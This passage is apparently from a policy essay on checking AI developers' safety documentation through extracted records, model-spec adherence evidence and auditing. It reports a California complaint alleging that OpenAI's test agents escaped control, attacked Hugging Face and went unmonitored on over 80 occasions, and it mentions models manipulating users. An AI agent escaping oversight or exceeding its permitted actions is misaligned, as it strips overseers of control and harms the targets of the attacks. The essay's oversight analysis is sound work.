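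**Checking documents cannot establish that an internal safeguard works.** According to California's complaint, OpenAI had assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. The complaint alleges that for weeks before the Hugging Face attack, the company missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped, and that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. The complaint also states that OpenAI has told the Attorney General's office of more than 80 occasions when it lost control of its agents during testing.

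If this is right, a program reading OpenAI's documents before July could have entered "monitored: yes", with a genuine evidence span, and been wrong about what mattered. Even the most careful extraction would not have produced the figure of 80, which took an investigation to obtain.

### Behavioural evidence and process evidence

Some developers publish a model spec, a document that describes how their models should behave. Outsiders can partly test many of a spec's promises by using the model, so specs are a useful case for working out what evidence would be enough to show that a developer keeps its commitments. *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, Chan's analysis for the research organisation GovAI, divides the evidence into two kinds.

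Behavioural evidence comes from what models do. It includes outsiders' own experience with a model, published evaluations and reports of incidents. Chan identifies four weaknesses:

- Some violations are hard to notice. A user whom a model has manipulated may never realise it.
- A test may not measure the behaviour it is meant to measure. Safeguards can weaken over extremely long conversations, for example, and a short test wouldn't show this.
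- It can be unclear whether anyone tested a behaviour at all. The GPT-5.3-Codex card covers destruction of data, but doesn't clearly evaluate whether the model pauses to ask for approval when it should.
- A single incident doesn't show whether the fault is isolated or systemic.

Process evidence comes from what the developer does to make the model follow the spec, such as red-teaming, filtering, or making a named employee responsible. Companies' documents can omit the process that matters most. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok made frequent antisemitic comments after an unauthorised change to its system prompt, the instructions it receives before every conversation. The risk framework xAI published that August described no measures to prevent such changes.

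Chan wants system cards to report an evaluation for every behaviour in the spec, or explain why there is none. An extraction program could help a good deal by listing the behaviours in the spec, looking for a matching test in the card, and marking each behaviour as tested, explained or blank. The blanks would show where a company has made a promise without publishing any evidence about it, though they wouldn't be violations.

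The adherence scores would be harder to use. Chan doubts that even the difference between 95% and 98% adherence would always be meaningful. In a million relevant conversations, 98% adherence means 20,000 violations. That number may be tolerable if the violations are poor expressions of uncertainty, but not if they are sexual content involving minors, which OpenAI's spec forbids absolutely.

Process evidence can be just as hard to verify, since a company may not follow the process it describes. Chan mentions a technical remedy in which hardware would sign a statement that lets outsiders confirm that the system prompt in use matches the published one. This could slow the model down and would cover only one of many processes.

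The European rules don't fill this gap for the public. Signatories of the Code's safety chapter must submit their specs to the AI Office. They may also have to document how well their models follow those specs, but only for behaviours connected to a systemic risk. The Code doesn't specify lawbreaking by a model as such a risk, for instance.

### What an auditor could do with the records

An auditor with access to a company's staff and files can check things that an outsider can't, but has limited time. Extracted records are most useful for deciding where to spend it.

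**Selecting claims to test.** Suppose a company's documents contain 200 checkable claims, ten of which are false. An auditor who tests 20 at random will find one false claim on average. If a program flags 40 claims as doubtful and five of those are false, an auditor who tests 20 of the flagged claims will find 2.5 on average. Sensible reasons to flag a claim include a score close to a threshold, a result that only the developer has reported, and a safeguard that the decision to release depended on. The auditor should still test some unflagged claims, because the other five false claims are among them.

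A program can look for contradictions by comparing what a company wrote about the same subject in its system card, framework, blog posts and, if the auditor has them, confidential filings. If it finds an apparent contradiction, the auditor should ask the company about it before drawing a conclusion. For example, Anthropic's two statements about automated AI research in November 2026 looked contradictory but could both be true.

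**Spotting dropped disclosures.** If three consecutive system cards from a company give the number of runs for a cyberattack test and the next one doesn't, a program that compares records will find the gap, but a person reading only the newest card probably won't. SB 53 requires a company to justify material changes to its framework, but not to explain why a result has disappeared from its release reports, so the auditor will have to ask. The reason may be harmless. For example, the company may have replaced an outdated test.

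An evidence span lets an auditor make a precise request. Instead of asking for "information on cybersecurity testing", the auditor can quote the sentence that reports the score and ask for the logs of every run of that test, the exact version of the model, and the names of the people who approved the result. In California, a company that redacts a passage must keep the original for five years.

The records would also help an investigator evaluate the reply. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026) quotes the state's complaint that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. An investigator with a complete, dated record of what OpenAI had published could quickly identify which material was new. Getting anything more would still depend on the investigator's legal powers.

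### Publishing the data in machine-readable form

Many extraction errors would disappear if developers published the short file of essential fields that Mamirov and colleagues propose. For future work, Chae and colleagues list standard metadata formats, cryptographic signatures on model cards, and tools that preserve the information when someone modifies and re-releases a model. A signature would show who issued a card and that nobody had altered it since, but not that its contents were true.

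Voluntary model documentation suggests that developers need some outside pressure to document safety properly. Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Almost all (99.6%) had a model card, but only 75.2% had anything specific to safety, and the safety sections often contained only general warnings that a model "may generate harmful content". Download counts were almost unrelated to how much safety information a card contained, so popularity alone doesn't seem to lead to better documentation.

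Mandatory disclosures such as privacy notices and nutrition labels can become box-ticking. They often fail to inform the people they are for, cost money to produce, and can crowd out more useful information. Chae and colleagues reply that model cards are for technically capable developers, not ordinary consumers, and that a template should stay short. This reply is convincing for compliance checking, where the reader is a specialist or a program. It is also a reason not to turn a whole system card into fields, because a company's reasoning about risk needs prose.

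Developers will learn which fields affect their ratings and may write their documents to score well. Chae and colleagues' survey counted safety-related keywords, and a company could score higher on such a measure by adding one sentence that names the right dangers. Chan worries that pressure to show adherence could lead developers to write vaguer specs or leave out behaviours that are hard to achieve. The promises would then be easier to keep, but the models would be no safer.

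Chae and colleagues argue that selective disclosure is harder to sustain when a company's model card, usage policy and licence all have to agree. This seems a weak defence against hidden test results, since neither a usage policy nor a licence would contain any. Their other suggestion, independent audits, is much stronger. It would also help to ask for facts such as "number of runs" and "date of test" instead of judgements such as "adequately tested", because it is easier to prove that a date is false than that a judgement is too generous.

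**Exposure of security details.** Chan points out that a list of the measures a company monitors could help attackers get around them. A standard file wouldn't have to contain anything the PDF doesn't, but an empty field is more noticeable than an omitted paragraph, so companies might feel pressure to reveal too much. The best answer is to let them enter "withheld" and choose a reason from a fixed list. California already requires an explanation for each redaction, and Chan notes that a company can give a government client a version with fewer redactions than the public one. Reviewers could then count how often each company withholds a field and for what reason, without learning its contents.

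The benefits outweigh these objections for a short list of facts: the exact model version, the training compute and which stages of training it covers, and the date, number of runs, score and tester for each dangerous-capability test. New York's government could be the first to require such a file. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the state's Department of Financial Services may consider "additional reporting or publication requirements", so it might be able to require the file by regulation, without a new law.
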